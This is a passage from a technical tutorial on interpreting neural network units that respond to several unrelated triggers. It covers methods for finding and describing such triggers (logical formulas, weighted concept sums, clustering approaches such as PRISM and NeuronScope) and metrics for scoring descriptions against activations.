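| 196 | 196 | 19,110 | about 10⁵⁹ |

In the worst case, finding a unit's trigger requires testing every combination of parts. If a unit is on for exactly one combination of 20 parts, the other 1,048,575 tests all give zero and don't show which combination to try next.

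In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) record the gain from adding each part alone, and the smallest and largest gains from adding it across all combinations of the other parts. They tested every combination of 10 attention heads but had to sample combinations of 196 image patches. Measuring gains in activation this way distinguishes the three small units. In the OR unit, adding chess gives a gain of 1 when it is alone and 0 when Portuguese is already present. The corresponding gains are 0 and 1 in the AND unit, and 0.5 in both cases in the averaging unit.

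Sampling can make a part look more important than it is. Chess may raise the activation in all 500 sampled combinations but add nothing in one that wasn't sampled. Even when every combination is tested, these three numbers don't distinguish (a AND b) OR (c AND d) from a unit that needs all four conditions. In both units, each condition adds 0 alone, at least 0 in any combination and at most 1. The second differences that Aghilar and colleagues compute for pairs do distinguish them. With b and d present, the second difference for a and c is −1 in the first unit and +1 in the second.

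### Shortening the search

One way to save tests is to treat several parts as a group. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) introduces Archipelago, which scores a group by placing it on a baseline:

score of group = f(group present, rest at baseline) − f(baseline)

One can score several words as a group, such as "very bad" in "not very bad", separately from "not". Grouping assumes that the parts of each trigger end up together. If someone groups a with b and c with d in the four-condition unit, adding either group turns the unit on and removing either changes nothing, so the unit correctly looks like an OR of two triggers. But if they group a with c and b with d, adding either group does nothing and removing either turns the unit off, so it looks like an AND. Grouping neighbouring words works for phrases, but it can't separate a topic from a language, because both extend over the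 whole text.

Testing only pairs is sufficient only if no effect requires a particular combination of three or more parts. Aghilar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the output is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are 1. The second difference for any two inputs is −2 if the third is 0 and +2 if it is 1, which averages to zero, so some standard pair scores are zero for every pair. Others are plus or minus 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the inputs work in pairs. It is unclear how often hidden units behave like this, but a table of pair scores would not reveal it.

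Removing parts in sequence, as ACDC does, finds one sufficient combination quickly. Suppose the four conditions are among 20 parts of a text, and the other 16 have no effect:

1. Remove the parts one by one, restoring any whose removal turns the unit off. If a and b come first, this leaves c and d after 20 tests.
2. Start again from the full text with c missing. The unit is still on, so there must be another trigger. Going through the other 19 parts leaves a and b.
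3. Remove one part of each trigger from the full text, in all four possible ways. The unit is off every time, so there is no third trigger in this text.

This takes 44 tests instead of about a million. It assumes that adding a part never turns the unit off, which is false for a unit that responds to "chess and not Portuguese". It also becomes impractical if many combinations are sufficient to turn the unit on. A unit that turns on when any 10 of the 20 parts are present has 184,756 minimal combinations, and each search finds only one.

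As with attributions, looking at other inputs is often the shortcut that needs the least computation. Most texts that activate the OR unit meet only one of its conditions. Removing that condition turns the unit off, so single removals across these texts find both triggers. Testing the two conditions together on one of the 10 Portuguese texts about chess then takes four runs, however long the text is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small in a similar way, using a prior idea of what the heads did to guide their search through combinations.

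This shortcut assumes that each trigger occurs without the others somewhere in the dataset, and that the unit responds to it in the same way there. If snow and skis always appear together, someone has to produce an image with only one of them. A search based on known triggers also can't find unknown ones. If removing both chess and Portuguese from a text leaves the unit on, something else in that text is activating it.

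## Describing a unit that has several unrelated triggers

A unit that activates on either chess or Portuguese is easy to describe if someone already knows both triggers. Usually nobody knows them in advance, and a program has to propose them from the unit's activations. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found that most such programs write a single description per neuron. They also note that language models often write overly broad summaries, and that the result can change with the prompt or the model that writes it. For the "chess or Portuguese" unit, a program might produce "international culture", which merges the two triggers and fits many texts that don't activate the unit.

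A description with room for several triggers can be a logical formula, a weighted sum of concepts or a list of labels.

### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas search for formulas automatically, using images in which people have labelled every region. For each unit, the search works like this:

1. Enlarge the unit's activation maps to the size of the images, and mark the highest 0.5% of all positions as active.
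2. Score each of the 1,105 labelled concepts by its overlap with the active positions. The overlap is the number of positions that are active and match the concept, divided by the number that are active or match the concept.
3. Keep the ten best concepts. Extend each with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT, and keep the ten best of the resulting formulas.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length, and return the best one.

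For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts, badminton courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the overlap to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, so the eight concepts joined by OR probably describe one trigger. Across all units, going from one concept to ten raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099.

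Part of this increase comes from how easily an extra OR term raises the overlap. Suppose a formula has an overlap of I/U, and a new term covers n more positions, h of which are active. The new overlap is

(I + h) / (U + n − h),

which is higher than I/U whenever h/(n − h) > I/U. If the overlap is 0.059, the new term helps as long as about 5.6% of the positions it adds are active. The unit can therefore be inactive at 94% of them. A figure of 5.6% is still 11 times the average rate of 0.5%, so a random concept would rarely qualify. But a concept that often appears next to the real trigger might, and the search has more than a thousand to try.

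The formula can also omit a real trigger. In the example dataset, the neuron ReLU(3x + 2y) has higher activations on all 1,000 chess texts than on any other text, so its top 0.5% consists of 500 chess texts, and "chess" has an overlap of 500/1,000 = 0.5. Adding "OR Portuguese" lowers the overlap to 500/1,990 = 0.25, so the search rejects the addition.

Marking every non-zero activation as active avoids that problem but can give uninformative formulas high scores. A formula that is always true has an overlap equal to the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so it scores 0.6 for a unit that is active on 60% of inputs. Mu and Andreas used this lower threshold for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The formula for one unit had an overlap of 0.586, far above the usual values for images. It required a noun in the first sentence and excluded second sentences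 containing "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most sentence pairs probably meet these conditions, and Mu and Andreas listed the unit's function as unclear.

### A separate formula for each band of activation

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the search to a unit's whole range of activations in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They sorted the unit's non-zero activations into five bands with k-means, which divides values into a chosen number of groups so that each value is close to its group's average. They then found the best formula of three concepts for each band.

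For ReLU(3x + 2y), the non-zero activations are 5, 3 and 2. If each value has its own band, the search could return "chess AND Portuguese" for 5, "chess AND NOT Portuguese" for 3 and "Portuguese AND NOT chess" for 2. These formulas show that either condition is enough to activate the unit and that chess has the larger effect. For the OR unit, every non-zero activation is 1, so bands add no information and the formula has to contain both triggers.

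Searching five bands would be slow if the program had to compute the overlap of every candidate. La Rosa and colleagues calculate an upper limit on each formula's overlap from the sizes and positions of the labelled regions, and skip formulas that cannot have the highest overlap. In a test on the top activations of 100 units, this cut the number of full calculations per unit from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from more than an hour to less than two minutes. Because the limit is never below the true overlap, the search still finds the best formula among the candidates it considers.

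In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, one unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, which are unrelated, in different bands of activation. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units had unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the top activations. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgement subjective, and some increase was inevitable because describing a unit with five formulas instead of one gives more chances of a mismatch.

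The formulas for weak activations are also suspect. In the lowest activation band, 93% of units had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label in every band of untrained networks, so the search returns such labels even when a unit has learned nothing. Yet the lowest band had the highest average overlap, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest band. Running the search on an untrained network is a useful control because it shows which labels and scores can arise by chance.

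### Weighted sums of concepts

A formula is either true or false, so it cannot say how strongly a unit responds. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit with a weighted sum, such as 3 × snow + 1 × dog. They find the concepts and weights in three steps:

1. For each image and concept, estimate the probability that a person would say the concept is present. This estimate can come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.
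2. Fit weights for thousands of concepts at once by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero.
3. Build a short list from the concepts with the largest weights. At each step, try ten of them, refit the sum with each, and keep the one that most improves the correlation with the unit's activations on a separate set of images. Stop at ten concepts, or when the best improvement is below 0.02.

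On images not used for fitting, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations in the last block of ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which uses a single concept. These descriptions contained 4.7 concepts on average. In another image classifier, the method described one unit as responding to military ships, military aircraft and bald eagles.

A weighted sum handles units like ReLU(3x + 2y) well because it can give each trigger its own strength, but it cannot represent saturation. The table shows the best weighted sum plus a constant for the OR unit in two datasets: the example dataset, where the two conditions rarely occur together, and one where all four combinations are equally common.

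| x (chess) | y (Portuguese) | OR unit | Prediction, example dataset | Prediction, equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.25 |

In both datasets, the sum overestimates the activation when both conditions hold. In the example dataset it predicts almost twice the true activation, but this happens on so few texts that the correlation is still 0.997. The weights of 0.99 are also nearly the same as those for ReLU(x + y), which does reach 2 on these texts, so neither the correlation nor the weights would show that the OR unit saturates.

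Adding a third concept, "chess in Portuguese", with a weight of −1 would make the description exact, because the OR unit equals x + y − xy. But it would raise the correlation by only 0.003, and the search stops when no concept adds at least 0.02. The same rule can exclude a rare trigger. If one trigger accounts for 97% of a sparse unit's activations and another for 3%, all equally strong, the common trigger alone has a correlation of about 0.985, so the rare one could add only about 0.015, which is below the threshold.

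### Clusters of inputs, each with its own label

Formulas and weighted sums need a fixed set of concepts. A program can instead group the inputs that activate a unit and ask a language model to label each group. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this for language models:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts of 512 tokens each, spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's average activations.
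2. Convert each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Sort the embeddings into five clusters with k-means.
4. Give a language model the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most activating tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.

PRISM also measures how similar the five labels are. It gave very different labels to a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. For another unit, nearly all the labels mentioned units of time, which suggests that PRISM had split one trigger into five labels.

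To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts to fit each one. The table shows the probability that such a text activates the unit more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance level. "Learned features" come from sparse autoencoders.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small learned features | Gemma 2 learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
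| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five labels gives PRISM an advantage over a method that produces only one. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels chosen at random from other neurons, the best of the five scored 0.65, about as high as the earlier method's single description. PRISM's best-label score of 0.85 is well above that, so at least one of its labels usually fits. But a list of triggers is correct only if every label on it fits, and PRISM's average scores are much lower.

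The clusters also depend on how the embedding model measures similarity, which may have little to do with the unit. If a unit responds to commas, its activating texts might form clusters about cooking, football, law, travel and medicine, and a language model could report five triggers where there is one. Marking the activating tokens makes this less likely, but it doesn't change the clusters, which have already been formed. DUNE avoids this problem by clustering the contributions that a neuron receives from the layer below.

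Clustering whole texts is especially misleading when two triggers often occur in the same text. Suppose 1,000 texts activate the OR unit: 100 in English about chess, 100 in Portuguese about other subjects, and 800 in Portuguese about chess. To keep the example simple, let each text's embedding be just (x, y). K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the texts and the centres of their clusters. With two clusters, the possible groupings are:

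| One cluster | Other cluster | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| English chess | All Portuguese texts | 88.9 |
| Portuguese, other subjects | All chess texts | 88.9 |
| Portuguese chess | Everything else | 100 |

The first two groupings are equally good, so the result depends on where the algorithm starts. With the grouping in the first row, eight-ninths of the texts in the Portuguese cluster are about chess. The labels would probably be "chess in English" and "chess in Portuguese", and the unit would look like a chess detector. With the grouping in the second row, it would look like a Portuguese detector. Two clusters are therefore misleading even though the unit has exactly two triggers. Three clusters would separate the texts perfectly, but "chess in Portuguese" would then appear as a third trigger.

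The unit's activations cannot resolve this because they are 1 on all 1,000 texts. Clustering only the marked tokens and the words just before them would help separate triggers in different parts of a text, such as a chess term in one paragraph and a recipe in another, but not chess and Portuguese, which can be present in the same word.

### Clusters of explanations, revised by feedback

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters explanations instead of inputs. A language model reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes several broad explanations. Another step splits these into statements with one condition each. The program then clusters the statements by their embeddings and keeps the statement nearest the centre of each cluster.

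Finally, it revises each of these statements in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones. The score is the correlation between the neuron's activations on new texts and the activations that a separate model predicts from the statement.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three language models, using the 200 most often active neurons in each selected layer. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer compared with the same program without revision, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the result with an earlier single-description method only by showing the descriptions for a few neurons, so the scores don't show that listing several triggers predicts activations better than one good description.

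Revising each statement against all of a unit's activations can also mix the triggers together again. "Chess" accurately describes one of the OR unit's triggers, but its correlation with the unit in the example dataset is only 0.71, because it predicts no activation on Portuguese texts that aren't about chess. A broader statement that loosely covers both triggers could score higher. Scoring "chess" only on texts without Portuguese would avoid this, but that requires knowing the other trigger.

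The published examples show that clustering statements can both repeat triggers and lose them. One neuron's final list had six items, all about programming. Three of them concerned the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, which Python marks with "#". One of the original explanations said that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute", but the final list included nothing about calculation. The revision step could not restore this trigger because it only rewords the statements that clustering has selected.

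### How many triggers to list

The number of triggers in a description depends heavily on the settings of the method:

| Method | What determines the number | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| One formula | A maximum length | Up to 10 concepts |
| One formula per band | Five bands, three concepts in each | Up to 15 concepts |
| Weighted sum | A minimum gain of 0.02 and a maximum of 10 | 1.5 to 7.6 concepts, depending on the model |
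| PRISM | A fixed number of clusters | 5 labels |
| NeuronScope | How the statements cluster, with at least two in a cluster | 2.2 to 5.5 labels, depending on the model and layer |

The reasons for these settings have more to do with the quality and length of the descriptions than with the unit. Mu and Andreas stopped at ten concepts because longer formulas added little for images, although for the language model the overlap was still rising beyond 30 concepts. La Rosa and colleagues chose five bands because more bands mostly repeated the same labels. PRISM's developers chose five clusters to balance coverage and readability, and left the effect of other numbers to future work.

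Oikarinen and Weng measure the gain from an extra trigger on separate data, which guards against adding concepts that fit by accident. But a description can predict well and still list one trigger as several. NeuronScope lists three for a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each item includes the one before it, so if the last is correct, the other two are redundant.

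As with the "pets" unit, testing a new input would help settle this. A small town with no notable institution should activate the neuron if the broadest label is right, but not if the neuron responds only to well-known towns.

Starting with too many labels is safer than starting with too few, because a redundant label is easy to test and remove, while a vague label that covers two triggers doesn't show which triggers to separate.

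### Which trigger was responsible, and what is missing

None of these descriptions shows which trigger caused the activation on a particular input. For a Portuguese text about chess, either condition alone makes the formula "chess OR Portuguese" true. The weighted sum gives each condition 0.99, and PRISM puts the text in one cluster even though it contains both triggers.

La Rosa and colleagues come closest to testing causes. They hide everything in an image except the regions that match a formula, then compare the unit's new activation map with the original using cosine similarity. This measure compares the pattern of activation but ignores its overall strength, so it could equal 1 even if every activation fell by 90%. It averaged 0.58 in the highest band and 0.64 in the lowest, where most labels were meaningless. The test also keeps all the concepts in a formula visible together, so it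 would not separate their effects. Removing and adding the listed conditions one at a time and together, as described in the previous section, gives much better evidence, and a short list keeps the number of tests manageable.

A list of triggers may also be incomplete. Search limits, minimum gains and fixed numbers of clusters can exclude a real trigger, and each method considers only the inputs and concepts it receives. In tests by La Rosa and colleagues, ordinary three-concept formulas left out a great deal even in the top 0.5% of activations. On average, the active region overlapped anything matching the formula in only 14% of the images with activations that high.

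The inputs that a description doesn't cover are a good place to look for more triggers. For the OR unit, someone who had listed only "chess" could set aside all the chess texts and read a sample of the other 990 texts that activate the unit, all of which would be in Portuguese. This works less well for a dense unit, which may have tens of thousands of uncovered inputs, many of them activating it only weakly.

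## Scoring a description against the unit's activations

A description is a claim about which inputs activate a unit, so it can be tested on inputs that weren't used to write it. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that almost all published tests of this kind compare the same two lists of numbers. The activation vector a contains the unit's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The concept vector c contains the probability that the description fits each input, which can come from existing labels, human raters or another model.

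Several metrics need yes-or-no values. For these, the tester counts the unit as active on the inputs with the highest activations, such as the top 1%, and rounds each concept value to 0 or 1. Then:

- recall = active inputs that fit the description / all active inputs
- precision = active inputs that fit the description / all inputs that fit it
- overlap = active inputs that fit the description / all inputs that are active, fit it, or both

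Recall here is the share of active inputs that show the concept. Some papers swap the names of recall and precision because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept. Overlap is also called intersection over union (IoU). The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order.

Correlation uses the full range of activations. With N inputs,

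correlation = (1/N) × sum of (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c).

The "pets" unit shows how these metrics differ. It is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
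| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that description fits every image, so its concept vector is constant. In the most common human test, people look at a unit's top examples and judge whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

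### Deleting labels and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to test the metrics. They started with a concept that matched a neuron well and corrupted the concept's labels in two ways. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which imitates a description that is too general.

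Either change makes the description worse, so its score should fall. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. This applied both to real neurons from vision and language models and to simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows how often some of the metrics fell for the real neurons:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
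|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | yes |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | yes |
| Overlap | 93.62% | 99.81% | yes |
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% | no |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.81% | 99.34% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random samples | 87.83% | 60.26% | no |

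AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for "fits the description" changes. Of the 18 metrics, the five marked "yes" passed, two gave inconclusive results, and 11 failed.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on one text in 2,000 and its description is perfect. Doubling the number of texts labelled as fitting the description adds one wrong label per 2,000 texts. Accuracy, the share of texts on which the description and the unit agree, falls only from 1 to 0.9995, even though half of the texts now labelled as fitting don't activate the unit.

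Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on texts that fit the description minus its average on texts that don't. Deleting half the labels barely lowers this score, because the first average stays the same and the second, which includes many texts on which the unit is off, barely rises. Inverse AUC, the measure used for PRISM's labels in the previous section, has a similar weakness and fell for only 52.81% of neurons in the missing-labels test. A label can therefore score well on inverse AUC while covering only a small part of what activates the unit.

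Top-and-random sampling takes half the inputs from those that activate the unit most and half from the whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. In the example of the unit active on one text in 2,000, the chance that the 25 random texts include any of the wrong labels is about 1.2%, so correlation on such a sample behaves much like recall.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with known functions, such as the outputs of a classifier, and measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged only 0.66 when computed on top-and-random samples.

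Cosine similarity is risky for dense units because it depends on a unit's average activation. If we add 1 to every activation of the "chess or Portuguese" unit in the example dataset, the correct description's cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.27, while the description "any text" scores 0.99. The correct description's correlation stays at 1.

### When the description names one trigger out of two

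A description that names only one trigger of a disjunctive unit is too specific, just like "dog" for the pets unit. Here are the scores of several descriptions of the OR unit, which is active on 1,990 of the 100,000 texts:

| Description | Texts that fit | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess or Portuguese | 1,990 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chess | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
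| a random half of the correct labels | 995 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| chess in Portuguese | 10 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

All four have perfect precision, including "chess in Portuguese", which wrongly suggests that the unit needs both conditions. "Chess" and the random half score nearly the same because the OR unit is equally active on all 1,990 texts, so their scores depend only on how many of those texts they miss.

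The two errors can get very different scores. For example, the 1,000 strongest activations of the neuron ReLU(3x + 2y) are all on chess texts. If only these count as active, the description "chess" has perfect recall, precision and overlap, even though it omits Portuguese. Deleting a random half of the chess labels would lower recall and overlap to about 0.5, so overlap would pass the missing-labels test here without detecting the omission. Correlation does detect it, rising from 0.83 for "chess" to 0.98 for "chess or Portuguese".

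Top-and-random sampling usually misses the Portuguese trigger too. The 25 top texts are all about chess, and there is a 78% chance that the 25 random ones include no Portuguese text on another subject. In that case, "chess" fits every text in the sample that activates the neuron. The missing-labels test instead deletes labels at random, which would remove the labels of about half of the top texts. The 87.83% that top-and-random sampling gets on that test is therefore little evidence that it can detect a missing weaker trigger.

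The texts that "chess" misses are also all in Portuguese, while those missed by a random half have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the others. Reading the missed texts reveals this difference, which a score doesn't show. A missing trigger can also account for much less than half of the activations, and then leaving it out barely changes even the correlation.

### Simulation scoring and a test of its results

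In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring for language models. GPT-4 reads a description of a neuron and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bills and colleagues published descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8.

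These scores came from ten excerpts per neuron, five containing top activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can be misleading. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

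To check for such errors, Huang and colleagues took 300 of the 1,700 neurons and tested each description in both directions:

1. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, placed each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active on it.
2. They searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the description.

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and the F1 score 0.56. Descriptions assigned to random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so the original descriptions contained information about their neurons. But among these 300 neurons, the simulation score did not predict the F1 score (correlation −0.1). One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was not active on "Thursday" in a test sentence, but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

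The low recall is partly due to a stricter standard. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues claimed only that a description scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top activations. The wording of the descriptions also makes the concept vector uncertain. Over 30% of the descriptions contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes tomatoes.

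These tests are observational because they only record when the neuron is active. Huang and colleagues also ran an interventional test of whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. For a neuron described as responding to years, they would run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron's activation to its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

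They applied this test to groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. Swapping the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. It worked far better to choose neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour in the way the description predicted.

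A neuron can fail the interventional test even if its description correctly states what activates it. For example, if other neurons also carry the year, the model can still answer 2024 after we change one neuron. The result is a reason to be wary of using descriptions to choose which neurons to edit, but only the observational test measures whether a description correctly predicts activations.

### Using human raters beyond the top examples

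People can provide the concept vector too, but having them rate the whole dataset is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rating 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600. Raters also make mistakes, which matter most for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of those images and a rater is wrong 23% of the time, the rater will correctly mark 385 images as showing it and wrongly mark 11,385.

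To reduce the cost, the researchers used SigLIP, the model that matches images with text, to guess which images a description fits. When choosing images to show people, they favored those likely to have a large effect on the correlation, and corrected for this with weights similar to those used earlier for sampling from activation bands. They chose a fifth of the images uniformly at random in case SigLIP's guesses were wrong.

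To account for rating mistakes, they combined several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule. Suppose three people rate an image for a concept with a prior probability of 5%, and each is wrong 23% of the time. If two say yes and one says no, the probability that the concept is present is only 15%, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three yeses raise it only to 66%. In the main results, SigLIP's estimate replaced the fixed 5% prior.

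Together, these changes reduced the study's cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with three people rating each of 180 images per description. Linear Explanations, which fits weighted sums of concepts, had the highest correlation, even though the researchers limited it to one concept per neuron. They think it did best because it was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on top activations and write descriptions that are too specific.

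The comparison may favour Linear Explanations, because that method also used SigLIP to find its concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), also reports results with a prior that doesn't depend on SigLIP. Linear Explanations still came first, but by a smaller margin.

The best average correlation was only about 0.2. If a description names only some of a sparse unit's triggers, and all the triggers are equally strong, its correlation is roughly the square root of its recall. Naming one of 25 equally common triggers would therefore give a correlation of about 0.2. A poor description of a unit with a single trigger could give the same correlation, so the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

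People rated only single-concept descriptions, partly because longer ones need a separate rating for each concept. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would find lists of triggers accurate. In an automated comparison that used SigLIP instead of raters, longer descriptions scored higher. In ResNet-50, a version of Linear Explanations based on class labels had a correlation of 0.18 when its descriptions used one concept and 0.29 when they used about four.

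### Generating new inputs from the description

Another way to test a description is to generate inputs that fit it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for image classifiers:

1. Select neurons whose strong activations stand out from their usual ones. The 99th percentile of a neuron's activations must be more than ten times its median.
2. Crop the top 20 images to the region that most activates the neuron, group similar crops, and propose two concepts for each group.
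3. Generate images of each concept and measure its activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary images do.
4. Discard the concepts whose activation rate is below the average for all concepts.

For one neuron, the crops suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated images of these concepts had activation rates of 0.26 and 0.98 respectively, so only the coat remained as a candidate. This test suits units with several triggers because each trigger should activate the unit on its own, so one can check each separately.

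Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86% in ResNet-50, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. However, they calculated this average after discarding the concepts with low rates, which automatically raises it. If four concepts have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the two below the average raises the average from 0.55 to 0.85. Without this step, their average was 73%, so about half of the advantage over CLIP-Dissect remained. The selection step also tends to exclude dense units, because a unit that is often active has a high median.

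The activation rate measures precision, so it can reveal a false trigger but not a missing one. For the OR unit, the descriptions "chess", "Portuguese" and "chess in Portuguese" would all score 100%. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated inputs with a test of recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Units built to have two triggers

A direct test of whether a method can find several triggers requires units with several known triggers. The classifier outputs that Oikarinen and colleagues used have only one correct class each. But any number computed from the input can serve as a unit, so one can build a disjunctive unit by taking the larger of two outputs, such as those for "goldfish" and "tractor". A correct description of this unit must name both classes.

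The results should include the share of units for which the method finds both triggers, because average recall doesn't show this. Suppose one method finds both triggers for half of the units and neither for the rest, while another finds one trigger for every unit. If the triggers are equally common, both methods have an average recall of 0.5, but the second never gives a complete description. Multiplying one of the outputs by 0.3 before taking the larger of the two would test whether a method also finds a weak trigger.

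Such units are probably easier to describe than real neurons, since their triggers are familiar classes that the network has learned to recognise. If a method fails on these units, that is strong evidence against it, but success is only weak evidence that it finds every trigger of a real neuron.

### Predicting activations without knowing the cause

Every metric based on a and c gives the same score to two descriptions with the same concept vector. Suppose every Portuguese text in the example dataset that isn't about chess is a recipe, and there are no recipes in other languages. "Chess or recipes" and "chess or Portuguese" then fit the same 1,990 texts (1,000 about chess and 990 Portuguese recipes). Both descriptions correlate perfectly with the OR unit, although whether a text is a recipe has no effect on the unit.

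Generating new recipes would expose the error if some of them were in English, but a generator given only Portuguese recipes might produce only Portuguese ones. Translating an existing recipe into English is a better test, because it changes the language without changing the recipe. The unit would turn off, which would show that it was responding to the Portuguese.

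## Checking what the result owes to the data distribution

"Recipes" looked as good as "Portuguese" only because the dataset had no recipes in other languages. Every earlier step also depends on which inputs occur and how often. Ranking units by effect averages over a set of prompts. The top examples can show only triggers that the dataset contains, attribution needs a baseline that someone considers neutral or typical, and correlation gives common inputs more weight than rare ones. Two careful people with different datasets can therefore describe the same unit differently.

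### One neuron, four corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documented this problem in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers searched four corpora (Quora questions, questions paired with sentences that may answer them, Wikipedia, and books) for the sentences that most activated individual neurons and linear combinations of neurons. Annotators then looked for patterns in each set of sentences without knowing which experimental condition it came from.

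A neuron could seem to encode a single, simple concept in one corpus, while its top sentences in another corpus shared a different concept. Annotators found about 2.5 patterns per neuron. Linear combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so looking at directions instead of single neurons did not solve the problem.

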